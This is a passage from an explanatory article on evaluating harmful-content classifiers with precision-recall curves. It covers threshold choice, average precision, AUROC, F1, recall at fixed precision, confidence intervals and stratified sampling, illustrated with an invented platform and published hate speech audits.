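| 0.415 | 89.0% | 50.3% | 178 | 176 |
| 0.353 | 92.0% | 43.5% | 184 | 239 |
| 0.280 | 95.0% | 35.3% | 190 | 348 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.568 to 0.500 finds 8 more positives but adds 41 false positives. Lowering it by about the same amount, from 0.353 to 0.280, finds 6 more positives but adds 109 false positives. Some threshold changes have no effect. In the ten-post example, every threshold above 0.52 and up to 0.66 flags the same six posts.

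A precision-recall curve depends only on how the classifier ranks the posts, so rescaling the scores without changing their order leaves the curve unchanged but moves the lines on the threshold chart. A new version of a classifier could therefore have the same curve as the old one and still flag twice as many posts at a threshold of 0.80. Platforms that keep a fixed threshold need to redraw the threshold chart whenever the model changes.

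### What each end of the curve is for

Automatic removal should use a threshold from the left end of the curve, where precision is highest, because nobody checks the decision before the post disappears. If a horizontal line is drawn at the precision required for removal, the highest recall at which the curve reaches it is the share of harmful posts the platform can remove automatically. For example, TikTok's figures implied 95% precision for its automatic removals in the United States. If a classifier's curve stays above a line at 95% until 30% recall, the platform could remove 30% of harmful posts without a moderator. If the curve never reaches the line, no threshold gives the required precision, and the platform needs a better classifier or a human check. Precision is also least certain at the left end, because it is estimated from only a few flagged posts.

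The threshold for human review belongs further right on the curve, at higher recall, because low precision there mainly takes up moderators' time. A vertical line drawn at the recall the platform wants meets the curve at the corresponding precision. One divided by that precision gives the number of posts a moderator must judge for each harmful one, which is about five at the invented platform's loose threshold.

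A classifier can perform well at one end of the curve and poorly at the other. A filter that recognises copies of known terrorist videos might have high precision at the left end, where recall is low, but lose it sharply as recall rises, because it finds no new videos. A classifier for insults might never exceed 60% precision but still have 40% precision at almost full recall, which makes it unsuitable for automatic removal but very useful for selecting posts for human review.

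### Cliffs, plateaus and slopes

The slope of the curve at each point depends on the posts just below the threshold, which the system would flag next. Where the curve is level, those posts are harmful about as often as the posts already flagged. Where it falls steeply, most of them are harmless.

Three hypothetical classifiers have precision-recall curves that all pass through the invented platform's strict operating point, with 1,200 true positives and 499 false positives. If an engineer sets the threshold slightly too low and recall rises from 40% to 45%, each classifier finds 150 more harmful posts, but the number of additional false positives differs between them.

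| Shape of the curve | Precision at 45% recall | Extra false positives | Harmful share of the newly flagged posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 70% | 80 | 65% |
| Steady slope | 60% | 401 | 27% |
| Cliff | 35% | 2,008 | 7% |

On a plateau, setting the threshold a little too low does limited harm. Setting it too high is more wasteful, because it gives up recall for almost no gain in precision. A platform on a plateau should generally lower its threshold to move towards the right end, although the number of wrongful removals will still grow.

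A cliff usually means that many harmless posts have almost the same score. They may share a phrase that the classifier misreads, like the Hausa greeting in the Nigerian study, or the model may produce tied scores. Choosing a point right at the edge is risky, because a small change in the model or in what people are posting can push the whole group over the threshold in a day. It is safer to choose a point some distance to the left and accept slightly lower recall. Moderators can read a sample of the posts that make up the cliff. If one misread phrase explains most of them, fixing that error may turn the cliff into a plateau.

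When a curve slopes steadily, precision falls with every gain in recall, and no point stands out as the place to set the threshold. The right threshold then depends on how serious the platform considers each kind of error. Real curves often combine these shapes. The search engine curve in *Information Retrieval on the web and its evaluation* falls until about 25% recall, stays level until about 70%, and then falls again.

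The danger of a cliff also depends on how the scores are spaced. A plateau that covers 30 points of recall looks safe, but if the model's scores are crowded near 1, the whole plateau may lie between thresholds of 0.97 and 0.99. Rounding the threshold to one decimal place could then move it off the plateau, so the curve is best read together with the threshold chart.

### Curves for a day of tweets

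*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, the 2026 audit of Twitter, has the most extensive precision-recall curves for hate speech on a real platform. Tonneau and colleagues used a random sample of 30,000 original tweets in each of eight languages. Three native speakers labelled each tweet, and the lead author then checked every tweet that at least one of them had labelled hateful. The team tested Perspective API and up to five of the most downloaded open-source classifiers per language, without retraining any of them on the sample. For each language, they drew a curve for the classifier with the highest average precision, which was Perspective API in all eight.

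The baseline for each curve is the prevalence in its sample. The last column of the table shows average precision divided by that baseline, which is a rough guide to how far each ranking is from random.

| Language | Hateful tweets in 30,000 | Baseline | Average precision | Multiple of baseline (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 181 | 0.60% | 31% | 50 |
| Spanish | 97 | 0.32% | 28% | 85 |
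| Portuguese | 32 | 0.11% | 21% | 195 |
| German | 74 | 0.25% | 12% | 50 |
| English | 58 | 0.19% | 11% | 55 |
| Arabic | 76 | 0.25% | 8% | 30 |
| Indonesian | 37 | 0.12% | 8% | 65 |
| Turkish | 151 | 0.50% | 2% | 4 |

French leads partly because hateful tweets were more than five times as common in its sample as in the Portuguese one. Relative to its own baseline, the Portuguese ranking is the best of the eight, but it rests on only 32 hateful tweets, so each one changes recall by about three percentage points. The Turkish result is simpler to explain because Perspective API does not support Turkish, as Tonneau and colleagues noted in HateDay. The one open-source Turkish classifier in the audit did no better.

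Tonneau and colleagues found no threshold with both high precision and high recall in any language, so none of the eight curves comes near the top right corner. The curves are also low at the left end, where automatic removal needs them to be high, because precision stayed low even when the models flagged only their highest-scoring tweets. A platform that removed every tweet scoring above some threshold would either take down a large amount of permitted speech or leave most of the hate online.

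The same scores look much better when used to choose which tweets moderators review. About half of the hateful tweets ranked in the top 3.2% of scores. Moderators working through that group would find one hateful tweet in roughly every 22, compared with one in about 340 if they read tweets at random. The audit also simulates how many reviewers a platform would need to work this way.

These curves are not interchangeable with HateDay's because HateDay counts attacks on political groups as hate speech, while Twitter's policy, which the audit follows, protected people on grounds such as race, religion, gender and sexual orientation. If a classifier flags "Greens are vermin", the post is a true positive under HateDay's definition and a false positive under the audit's. The post's score is the same under both, so changing the definition can move the curve without any change in the model. Labels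 are uncertain even under a single definition, since the audit's annotators agreed only moderately on what was hateful, offensive or neutral.

GPT-5.1 appears on the audit's charts as a single cross for each language, because it gave yes-or-no answers instead of scores, which left no threshold to vary. We can't tell from one point whether a stricter setting would have improved its very low precision. The prompt may also have lowered precision, because it listed "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group as hate speech, while the annotators' definition required a direct attack or the promotion of violence.

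A model that answers yes or no can still produce a curve if its developer exposes the probability it assigns to "yes". Song and Lee tested four models on XD-Violence, a video benchmark, and with the same models and prompts, average precision was 49% when they scored the plain answers and 69% when they used the probabilities. Asking a model the same question many times and averaging its answers recovered part of the difference. The gain for hate speech in text could be larger or smaller, but either method would replace GPT-5.1's cross with a set of operating points that a platform could choose from.

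## What single scores leave out

A precision-recall curve contains many operating points, but people who compare classifiers usually want one number. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to check which measures appeared in 2,610 papers from three machine learning conferences held in 2024. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of the conferences, and AUROC was the most common at the third, a health conference. For rare harms, the usual alternatives to accuracy are average precision, AUROC, F1 and recall at a fixed precision. A classifier can rank highly on any of these four and still be unsuitable for its intended use.

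### Two models with the same average precision

Suppose two models score the invented platform's million posts, 3,000 of which are harmful. Model A has 90% precision up to 30% recall and 10% precision beyond that. Model B has 34% precision throughout. Average precision weights each precision value by the range of recall it covers, so A's is 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.34, the same as B's.

| | Model A | Model B |
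|---|---|---|
| Posts flagged at 30% recall | 1,000 | 2,647 |
| False positives at 30% recall | 100 | 1,747 |
| Posts flagged at 80% recall | 24,000 | 7,059 |
| False positives at 80% recall | 21,600 | 4,659 |
| Average precision | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| AUROC | 0.988 | 0.997 |
| Highest F1 at any threshold | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Recall at 90% precision | 30% | 0% |

With A, the platform can automatically remove 900 harmful posts while wrongly removing 100 harmless ones. B is unsuitable for automatic removal because about two in three of its removals would be wrong at any threshold. But B is much better for human review at 80% recall, since moderators would read about 7,060 posts instead of 24,000. A platform with both models could use A to remove posts and B to select posts for review, but their average precision doesn't show this. B has the higher AUROC and F1, while A has higher recall at 90% precision.

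### Average precision

To calculate average precision, lower the threshold step by step, multiply each increase in recall by the precision at that step, and add up the results:

Average precision = Σ (recall at this threshold − recall at the previous threshold) × precision at this threshold

Recall increases only when the newly flagged post is harmful, so if no scores are tied, average precision is the mean of the precisions at each harmful post. For the ten labelled posts used earlier to draw a curve, those precisions are 100%, 67%, 75% and 57%, and the average precision is 0.747.

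A high average precision requires harmful posts near the top of the ranking, where a single harmless post can lower precision a great deal. But the score weights every range of recall equally, whether or not the platform would ever operate there. Classifier B scores 0.34 even though its precision is too low for automatic removal at every level of recall.

Average precision also depends on prevalence. According to *meval* (2025), which presents a toolbox for analysing model performance, neither average precision nor F1 is meaningfully comparable between samples with different base rates. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, simulated classifiers at several prevalences and tried subtracting the random baseline from average precision, dividing by it, and rescaling the result. None of these adjustments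 removed the effect of prevalence, because the size of that effect depends on the shape of each classifier's curve. The multiples of the baseline given earlier for eight languages are therefore only a rough comparison.

### AUROC

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves, and AUROC is the area under it. The same number comes from comparing every harmful post with every harmless one:

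AUROC = pairs in which the harmful post scores higher / all harmful–harmless pairs

The ten labelled posts form 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of one harmful and one harmless post. The harmful post scores higher in 19 of them, so AUROC is 0.79. A random ranking has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1, whatever the prevalence.

AUROC gives equal weight to every correctly ordered pair of harmful and harmless posts, wherever the pair sits in the ranking. A small shortfall from 1 can represent many false positives. One minus AUROC is the share of harmless posts that outrank a harmful one, averaged over the harmful posts. This is 1.2%, or about 12,300 posts, for model A (AUROC 0.988) and 0.3%, or about 2,900 posts, for model B (0.997). Although the two scores differ by only 0.009, model A requires reviewing almost 17,000 more posts than model B at 80% recall.

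Harmless posts that are easy to classify raise AUROC further. Suppose another 997,000 harmless posts arrive, all scoring below every harmful post. B's AUROC rises from 0.997 to nearly 0.999, but its average precision stays at 0.34 because no threshold that a platform would use flags the new posts. Richardson and colleagues found the same pattern when they added low-scoring negatives to a real dataset on antibodies. They argue that the higher AUROC correctly reflects an easier problem. The ranking task as a whole does become easier, but a moderator's workload would not change.

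### F1

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall at one threshold:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two, so a classifier can't get a high F1 by flagging everything or by flagging only a few clear-cut cases. F1 is 0.31 at the loose threshold (19.4% precision, 80% recall) and 0.51 at the strict one (71% precision, 40% recall).

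F1 does not show whether precision or recall is low. A threshold with 90% precision and 30% recall has an F1 of 0.45, and so does one with 30% precision and 90% recall. On the invented platform, the first catches 900 harmful posts with 100 false positives, and the second catches 2,700 with 6,300 false positives. F1 also counts false positives and false negatives equally, although a false positive may lead to the removal of a harmless post and a false negative may leave a threat online. Variants such as F2, which gives more weight to recall, and F0.5, which gives more weight to precision, still reduce the two values to one.

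A reported F1 also depends on how the researchers set the threshold. *VAE-Inf* (2026) sets it so that the share of cases flagged equals the share that are positive. On a credit card dataset where 0.17% of transactions are fraudulent, it flags the highest-scoring 0.17%. This is a consistent rule for comparing models, but a platform that followed it would always flag as many posts as there are harmful ones, regardless of what it planned to do with the flagged posts. The threshold that maximises F1 has similar problems.

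Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) assessed 32 measures against two criteria in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. A measure's expected value should be best when the model gives the correct probabilities, and the measure should either ignore the consequences of errors or weigh them properly. F1 was the only measure that failed both criteria. Van Calster and colleagues also object that F1 changes if the two labels are swapped. At the strict threshold, F1 is 0.51 for finding harmful posts and 0.999 for finding harmless ones.

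### The dispute over rare classes

Many researchers believe that average precision is better than AUROC whenever positive cases are rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) made an influential argument for precision-recall curves in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. They simulated two classifiers that both had an AUROC of 0.8, although one ranked many more positives at the very top. The precision-recall curves and the areas under them reflected this difference.

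Saito and Rehmsmeier also tested the weaker classifier on ten times as many negatives. Its precision at 50% recall fell from about 75% to about 25%, as Bayes' rule implies, while its ROC curve did not change.

One example from real data has a prevalence close to that of many online harms. It contains 111 genes for microRNAs, short molecules that regulate other genes, and 13,444 other candidates. The program RNAmicro had the highest AUROC, 0.886, but the area under its precision-recall curve was only 0.054. MiRFinder had a lower AUROC, 0.772, but a larger precision-recall area, 0.106. It could reach about 25% precision at 25% recall, while the other programs were close to random. Someone who wanted a short list of likely genes would have picked the wrong program if they had chosen by AUROC.

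McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the general rule that people have drawn from results like these. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which average precision estimates. McDermott and colleagues prove three theorems about how it differs from AUROC, and the first puts the two measures in the same form:

AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

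AUPRC = 1 − (1 − prevalence) × E[FPR(t) / flagged share(t)]

Here t is the score of a harmful post chosen at random, E is the average over all such posts, FPR(t) is the false-positive rate with the threshold at t, and the flagged share is the proportion of all posts scoring above t. The two formulas differ only in the fixed prevalence term and in AUPRC's division by the flagged share. Because of that division, AUPRC gives false positives more weight at thresholds where the model flags few posts, while AUROC weights them equally at every threshold. The invented platform's strict threshold flags 0.17% of posts and its loose threshold flags 1.24%, so the same false-positive rate counts about seven times as much in AUPRC at the strict threshold.

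Theorem 2 concerns the smallest possible improvement to a ranking. McDermott and colleagues define a mistake as a harmless post ranked immediately above a harmful one, and fixing it means swapping the two. They prove that every such fix raises AUROC by the same amount but raises AUPRC more when the pair has higher scores. The ten labelled posts contain two mistakes, one near the top and one further down:

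| | Average precision | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original ranking | 0.747 | 0.792 |
| After swapping the posts at 0.93 and 0.88 | 0.830 | 0.833 |
| After swapping the posts at 0.66 and 0.52 | 0.771 | 0.833 |

Fixing the higher-ranked mistake adds three and a half times as much to average precision as fixing the lower-ranked one. That weighting suits a platform that wants to remove only its highest-scoring posts. A platform worried about missing harmful posts will set a low threshold and flag the top-ranked posts either way, so the lower-ranked mistake may matter more to it.

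Theorem 3 applies this to two groups with different prevalences. It assumes that the model is perfectly calibrated for the lower-prevalence group, meaning that among that group's posts with score p, a share p is harmful. As that group's prevalence approaches zero, the probability that the fix that would raise AUPRC most involves only the other group's posts approaches one. Calibrated scores for a group with very little harm are mostly low, so its mistakes are far down the ranking, where fixing them raises AUPRC only slightly.

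The theorem concerns a limit, so McDermott and colleagues also ran simulations with two groups, whose prevalences were 5% and 1%. In one version, they repeatedly fixed whichever mistake most improved the chosen measure. In a more realistic version, they randomly reshuffled the ranking 15 ways at each step, moving scores by up to three places, and kept the best result. Selecting by AUROC improved both groups together, while selecting by AUPRC favoured the group with 5% prevalence and, in the reshuffling version, made the other group's ranking worse. Each group had only 100 or 200 cases, so the group with 1% prevalence would have had just one or two positive cases on average.

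The evidence from real data is weaker. McDermott and colleagues trained models on four public datasets and compared groups by sex and by race. Results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences, but choosing models by AUPRC tended to favour the higher-prevalence group where prevalences differed more. Across the eight comparisons, this tendency grew with the difference in prevalence (rank correlation 0.905). They call the effect mild but point out that the prevalence ratios in these datasets were far below the fivefold ratio in their simulations.

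In HateDay, hate speech was more than eight times as common in the Indian sample as in the Kenyan one. If a company pools data from the two countries and picks the model with the highest average precision, the improvement may be mainly in India. The company can check for this by drawing a separate precision-recall curve for each country.

### Later replies and common ground

McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claimed the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) was better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited nothing for the claim, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make it. The claim was most often credited to Davis and Goadrich, who argued that the precision-recall curve can be more informative than the ROC curve but never claimed that AUPRC should be preferred.

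Richardson and colleagues responded to Saito and Rehmsmeier by noting that the ROC curves of the two simulated classifiers cross, which makes comparing the areas under them unreliable. They recommend a partial AUROC, which covers only false-positive rates up to a chosen limit. A limit of 10% was enough to distinguish the two classifiers. On the invented platform, a 10% limit would still allow 99,700 false positives, so a useful limit would have to be nearer 0.1%. Van Calster and colleagues reject such limits because the tolerable false-positive rate depends on prevalence and recall.

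In *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025), Van Calster and colleagues recommend AUROC for medical models and see "no grounds to call AUROC misleading", since it measures only how well a model separates the two classes. They criticise AUPRC for ignoring true negatives, but concede that these may be largely irrelevant in some uses outside medicine. Moderation is arguably one such use, because almost every harmless post stays up at any threshold a platform would consider.

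The disagreement has continued into 2026. *VAE-Inf* repeats the older advice and cites Saito and Rehmsmeier for it. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects both AUROC and AUPRC for its purpose of limiting the share of detections that are false. AUROC does not control that share, and AUPRC reflects how low it can go at a required recall. The paper instead sets a limit on the share and seeks the highest recall possible within it.

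Specifying the task resolves much of the dispute. Saito and Rehmsmeier were concerned with the top of the ranking, and McDermott and colleagues agree that AUPRC suits tasks where false positives are a serious problem and fairness between groups is not at stake. They prefer AUROC when missed cases are a serious problem, when scarce help has to be shared fairly between groups, or when nobody yet knows how the model will be used. Richardson and colleagues consider the precision-recall curve highly informative for comparing classifiers on the same dataset. Both sides can accept that the right measure depends on the intended use, not on rarity alone.

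Flores and colleagues base the choice of measure on whether decisions are independent or linked by a fixed quota, and on whether the threshold is known in advance. Automatic removal decisions are usually independent, because removing one post does not prevent the platform from removing another. A review team with limited time has a quota, and if the size of the quota is known, the natural measure is precision among the top K posts, where K is the number the team can read.

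The size of the quota can reverse the ranking of models A and B. If moderators can read 1,000 posts, A gives them 900 harmful ones and B gives them 340. If they can read 5,000, B gives them 1,700, but A still gives them 900, because its next 8,000 posts are all harmless, which lowers its precision from 90% to 10%.

### Recall at a fixed precision

Recall at a fixed precision is the highest recall at which the curve still reaches the precision required for removal. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SIRF*, use it as the main measure for a model that the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu has deployed to classify accounts as risky, borderline or benign. In simplified notation, their definition for a required precision P is:

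t* = the lowest threshold t at which precision(t) ≥ P

Recall@P = recall at t*

Among the ten labelled posts, thresholds of 0.97 and 0.81 both give at least 75% precision. Recall at 75% precision is measured at the lower threshold, 0.81, and is 75%. Using the lowest qualifying threshold flags as many posts as the precision requirement allows.

The SIRF experiments show how much other scores can leave out. Wu and colleagues compared two versions of an 8-billion-parameter language model, one of which had extra training on text about the platform's policies. They tested both on 1,000 accounts, 596 of them risky.

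| | Without policy training | With policy training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84.0% | 83.5% |
| F1, averaged over the three classes | 81.9% | 80.4% |
| Recall of risky accounts at 90% precision | 83.4% | 84.7% |
| Recall of risky accounts at 95% precision | 56.2% | 71.3% |

The version without policy training scores slightly higher on accuracy and F1. But at the required 95% precision, the version with policy training finds about 425 risky accounts instead of 335, so a company choosing by F1 would have rejected the model that can handle about 90 more risky accounts automatically.

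In the same table, the advantage at 90% precision is only 1.3 percentage points, so someone who saw only the figure for 95% would overestimate the difference between the models. For benign accounts, policy training lowers recall from 27.3% to 20.1% at 95% precision but raises it from 46.8% to 54.5% at 90%. Xiaohongshu releases benign accounts at a precision between 85% and 90%, where policy training helps.

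Recall at a fixed precision can also change abruptly. For the ten labelled posts, raising the required precision from 75% to 80% cuts recall from 75% to 25%. When Wu and colleagues shortened SIRF's prompt by 13% by trimming its policy text, recall at 90% precision barely changed, but recall at 95% precision fell from 71.3% to 66.9%. They acknowledge that a few accounts near the threshold can shift the result, and rely on the whole range of precision levels instead. On a second test set, with about 200 accounts for each detailed category, the untrimmed prompt's advantage in recall at 95% precision was only 1.4 points.

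These results do not carry over to rare harms, because almost 60% of the accounts in the main test set were risky. At that share, 71.3% recall and 95% precision imply a false-positive rate of about 5.5%. The same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 4% at the invented platform's 0.3% prevalence. In one of its two deployments, SIRF judges only accounts that a simpler model has already flagged, so harm is probably much more common among those accounts than on the platform as a whole.

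Recall at a fixed precision depends only on the ranking, as average precision and AUROC do. It is the most direct of the four measures for a removal rule, but it describes only one operating point. Model A's 30% recall at 90% precision does not show that 8,000 harmless posts lie just below the threshold.

### When one score is enough

A single score is safe for choosing between two models on the same test set if one model has higher precision than the other at every level of recall. Davis and Goadrich proved that the better model's ROC curve then also lies above the other's. *Resolving power* (Beam, 2023) explains that average precision and AUROC must therefore rank the two models the same way. The better model's highest F1 and its recall at a fixed precision can't be lower than the other's, though they may be equal. The score still does not show whether the better model is good enough to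 use.

A single score can also be enough once the platform has decided how it will use the classifier. If it will remove posts automatically at 95% precision, recall at that precision is the right score for comparing models, provided the estimate is reliable. If moderators will read exactly 5,000 posts a day, precision among the 5,000 highest-scoring posts is enough to compare how many harmful posts they would find. Neither score will help if the removal rule or the number of moderators changes.

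During development, engineers may compare hundreds of similar versions of a model and can't inspect every curve. Beam ran simulations to test whether AUROC or AUPRC better detects small improvements despite random variation between samples. AUROC usually did better, by about 10% in most conditions and by around 30% for weak models at 1% prevalence. AUPRC did better only for excellent models, with an AUROC of 0.95, when no more than 20% of cases were positive. A strong moderation classifier probably belongs in that group, though Beam did not test prevalences below 1% and assumed that each improvement raises the scores of all positive cases equally. Engineers can use average precision to narrow hundreds of versions down to a few, then compare those versions' curves at the precision or recall the platform needs.

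## How to measure and report the curve with few harmful examples

Suppose moderators on the invented platform label 20,000 posts drawn at random. At a prevalence of 0.3%, about 60 of them will be harmful. If the classifier flags 48 of those 60 at the loose threshold, its measured recall is 80%, but another random sample of 20,000 posts would give a somewhat different figure. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. Here the interval is 68% to 88%, so the classifier may miss between one in eight and one in three harmful posts.

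Each HateDay sample had 20,000 tweets, and Tonneau and colleagues found between 31 (Kenya) and 430 (India) of them hateful. A measured recall of about 80% would have an interval of 64% to 91% with 31 hateful tweets, and 76% to 84% with 430.

### The interval around one operating point

Recall is the share of harmful posts that the classifier catches, so the sample size is 60, not 20,000. The textbook formula, called the Wald interval, is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the measured recall and n is the number of harmful posts. Here it gives 70% to 90%. The formula is unreliable when p is close to 0 or 1. If the classifier had caught all 60 harmful posts, the interval would run from 100% to 100%, even though a sample of 60 leaves some uncertainty about recall.

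The Wilson interval avoids this. With z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

(np + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± z × √(np(1 − p) + z²/4) / (n + z²)

Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, explains that the Wilson formula in effect adds about four imaginary cases, half of them successes and half failures. These cases pull the middle of the interval towards 50%, strongly when n is small and hardly at all when it is large. For 48 out of 60 (80%), the middle is 78.2% and the margin is 10 points. In Anglin's example, a recall of 88% measured on 30 texts has a Wald interval of 76.3% to 99.6% and a Wilson interval of 71.9% to 95.5%. On 300 texts, the two intervals differ by about half a point at each end.

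The same formula works for precision, with n as the number of flagged posts. At the loose threshold, 48 of the 247 flagged posts in the sample are harmful, so precision is 19%, with an interval of 15% to 25%. At the strict threshold, 24 of 34 are harmful, so precision is 71%, with an interval of 54% to 83%. Halving the width of the recall interval would take four times as many random posts, or about 80,000.

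These formulas assume that the posts are independent, which isn't true when one account writes many of them. If the 60 harmful posts came from 20 accounts that each posted the same message three times, the sample would contain only 20 independent observations, and the interval for 80% recall would widen to 58–92%. Anglin recommends adjusting the sample size for posts that share an author, or resampling authors instead of individual posts.

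### Why the high-precision end is the least certain

A random sample may contain only a few flagged posts at the left end of the curve, which matters most for automatic removal. If a threshold flags ten posts and nine are harmful, measured precision is 90%, but the Wilson interval runs from 60% to 98%.

Suppose the platform removes posts automatically only when the lower end of the interval for precision is at least 95%. The sample would then need at least 73 flagged posts, even if the classifier made no mistakes. A random sample of 20,000 posts contains only about 60 harmful ones, so even if a perfect classifier flagged all 60 and nothing else, the lower end would be 94%, just short of the requirement.

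The remedy is to label more of the highest-ranked posts. Wei and colleagues point out that precision is easy to estimate from a random sample of the posts a system has flagged. On the invented platform, the strict threshold flags 1,699 of the million posts. Labelling 400 of those at random would narrow the interval for precision from 54–83% to about 66–75%, with a fiftieth of the labelling work the original sample took. It would not improve the estimate of recall.

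### Bands for a whole curve

A curve needs an interval at every point, and the usual way to get one is the bootstrap, which treats the labelled sample as a stand-in for the platform and draws new samples from it:

1. Draw 20,000 posts at random from the 20,000 labelled ones, putting each post back after drawing it. Some posts will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Draw the precision-recall curve for the new sample.
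3. Repeat this 1,000 times or more.
4. At each level of recall, discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the precisions. What remains is the 95% band.

*ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems* (2026) resamples the positive and negative cases separately, which keeps the number of each fixed. This suits a ROC curve, which doesn't change with prevalence. But precision depends on prevalence, and 60 harmful posts in 20,000 are compatible with a prevalence from 0.23% to 0.39%. For a precision-recall curve from a random sample, resampling all the posts together includes that uncertainty in the confidence band.

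The bootstrap is weakest at the left end of the curve. If the six highest-scoring posts are all harmful, a threshold just below them has 100% precision in the sample and in every bootstrap sample, because there are no harmless posts above it to draw. The bootstrap interval then has zero width, while the Wilson interval runs from 61% to 100%. In Anglin's simulations, the simplest bootstrap interval and the Wald interval were the least accurate, and sometimes contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. Anglin's remedy is to add one or two imaginary successes and the same number of failures before resampling. For F1, which combines two proportions and so has no Wilson interval, the imaginary cases go into all four cells of the table of true and false positives and negatives.

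Bootstrap intervals show which of HateDay's comparisons are reliable. For English, Perspective API had an average precision of 10.1% (±3.5 points) and the best open-source model had 9.0% (±3.9), so the intervals overlap too much to tell which is better. Perspective API's average precision for French, 37.7% (±6), is clearly higher than for English. The margin of error was only 0.3 points on the English academic datasets, which are much larger but don't represent what people post.

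*Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) notes that bootstrap intervals of this kind assume a fixed system and reflect only the variability of the test data. They don't show how the result would change with next month's posts, a retrained model or a different definition of harm. For example, HateDay puts Perspective API's average precision for India at 42.9%, plus or minus 5.8 points, but it was 28% under the narrower definition in the 2026 audit of Twitter.

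### Estimating recall by sampling within score bands

Measuring recall takes many labels because the missed posts are scattered among far more harmless ones. At the loose threshold, the invented platform leaves 987,630 posts unflagged, of which 600, or 0.061%, are harmful. Estimating that share to within 20% would take about 158,000 randomly chosen labels, and the estimate would place recall between 77% and 83%.

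Wei and colleagues, who want platforms to report recall under EU law, propose stratified sampling instead. It uses a classifier's scores to decide where moderators should look:

1. Score every post and divide the posts into bands by score.
2. Label a random sample from each band.
3. Multiply the harmful share of each sample by the number of posts in its band, to estimate how many harmful posts the band contains.
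4. Divide the estimated number of harmful posts above the threshold by the estimated total. The result is recall.

On the invented platform, 12,000 labels might give these results:

| Score band | Posts | Labelled | Harmful posts found | Posts that each label represents | Estimated harmful posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12,370 | 1,000 | 194 | 12.4 | 2,400 |
| Just below the threshold | 27,630 | 3,000 | 40 | 9.2 | 368 |
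| Middle | 160,000 | 4,000 | 4 | 40 | 160 |
| Lowest | 800,000 | 4,000 | 0 | 200 | 0 |

Estimated recall is 2,400 / 2,928, or 82%, close to the true 80%. The weights in the fifth column are essential. Without them, the estimate would be 194 / 238, the proportion of the harmful posts found that were above the threshold, which depends on the moderators' sampling plan. On average, this design estimates the invented platform's recall about as precisely as labels on 29,000 randomly chosen posts would.

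Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the lowest band. If moderators had found one harmful post there, it would have represented 200, and estimated recall would have dropped to 77%. They found none in 4,000, but the upper limit of the Wilson interval for the harmful rate is 0.096%, or about 770 posts in the band, which would bring recall down to 65%.

Humans supply the labels, so using a poor classifier to define the bands makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias it. The choice of bands and the division of labels between them matter more. Wei and colleagues tested several options on the 1.7 million news comments they had used for their keyword filter, simulating annotation by hiding each comment's label until they selected it. A language model fine-tuned on a separate set of comments supplied the scores. The researchers aimed to estimate, to within 20%, the share of comments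 left up by the filter that were toxic, which was 4.1%.

The best designs needed up to half as many labels as random sampling, while the worst saved none. Bands with equal numbers of comments worked better than bands of equal width on the score scale. It also helped to label a small pilot sample in each band, estimate how much the labels varied, and assign the remaining labels to the bands with the most variation. A band needs few labels if nearly all its comments are harmless or nearly all are toxic. Using too many bands wasted effort because each needed its own pilot.

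The reduction in labels matters less as harm becomes rarer. The lowest prevalence in the simulation was 0.28%, close to the invented platform's. Random sampling would take about 34,000 labels at that prevalence, and stratified sampling still took more than 20,000. Larger pilot samples helped, because a small one finds too few toxic comments to show where the labels vary.

### Recall in six Reddit forums

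Wei and colleagues then applied the method to personal attacks in six Reddit forums, using comments from a December 2022 archive. They collected up to 100,000 comments per forum, divided them into eight equal bands and labelled 50 from each, 400 in all. The text of removed comments was mostly unavailable, so they counted every removal as a correctly removed attack. Counting every removal this way makes their recall figures upper bounds and mixes automated removals with those by volunteer moderators.

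The table gives their results. The number of attacks found and the last column are calculated from their figures.

| Forum | Attacks found in 400 labels | Labels needed, random | Labels needed, stratified | Recall, upper bound | Published 95% interval | Wilson-based interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/politics | 28 | 1,401 | 1,033 | 9.9% | 9.2–10.7% | 7–14% |
| r/AskReddit | 19 | 2,142 | 1,425 | 12.9% | 11.9–14.1% | 9–19% |
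| r/sex | 12 | 3,556 | 2,477 | 40.7% | 37.9–43.9% | 28–54% |
| r/pcmasterrace | 16 | 2,567 | 1,488 | 18.2% | 16.9–19.8% | 12–26% |
| r/wow | 17 | 2,455 | 2,078 | 15.0% | 13.6–16.6% | 10–22% |
| r/legaladvice | 6 | 7,591 | 5,027 | 83.6% | 81.4–86.0% | 70–92% |

Stratified sampling would save between 15% and 42% of the labels needed to estimate the share of attacks to within 20%, even though the model used to define the bands was trained on a different forum. The published intervals look too narrow. By the paper's own calculation, r/legaladvice needs 5,027 labels for a margin of 20%, yet the paper reports a margin of 17% from 400 labels for that forum's share of attacks, which is based on six comments. The Wilson-based intervals are slightly too wide because they ignore the modest gain from stratification, but they are probably more accurate.

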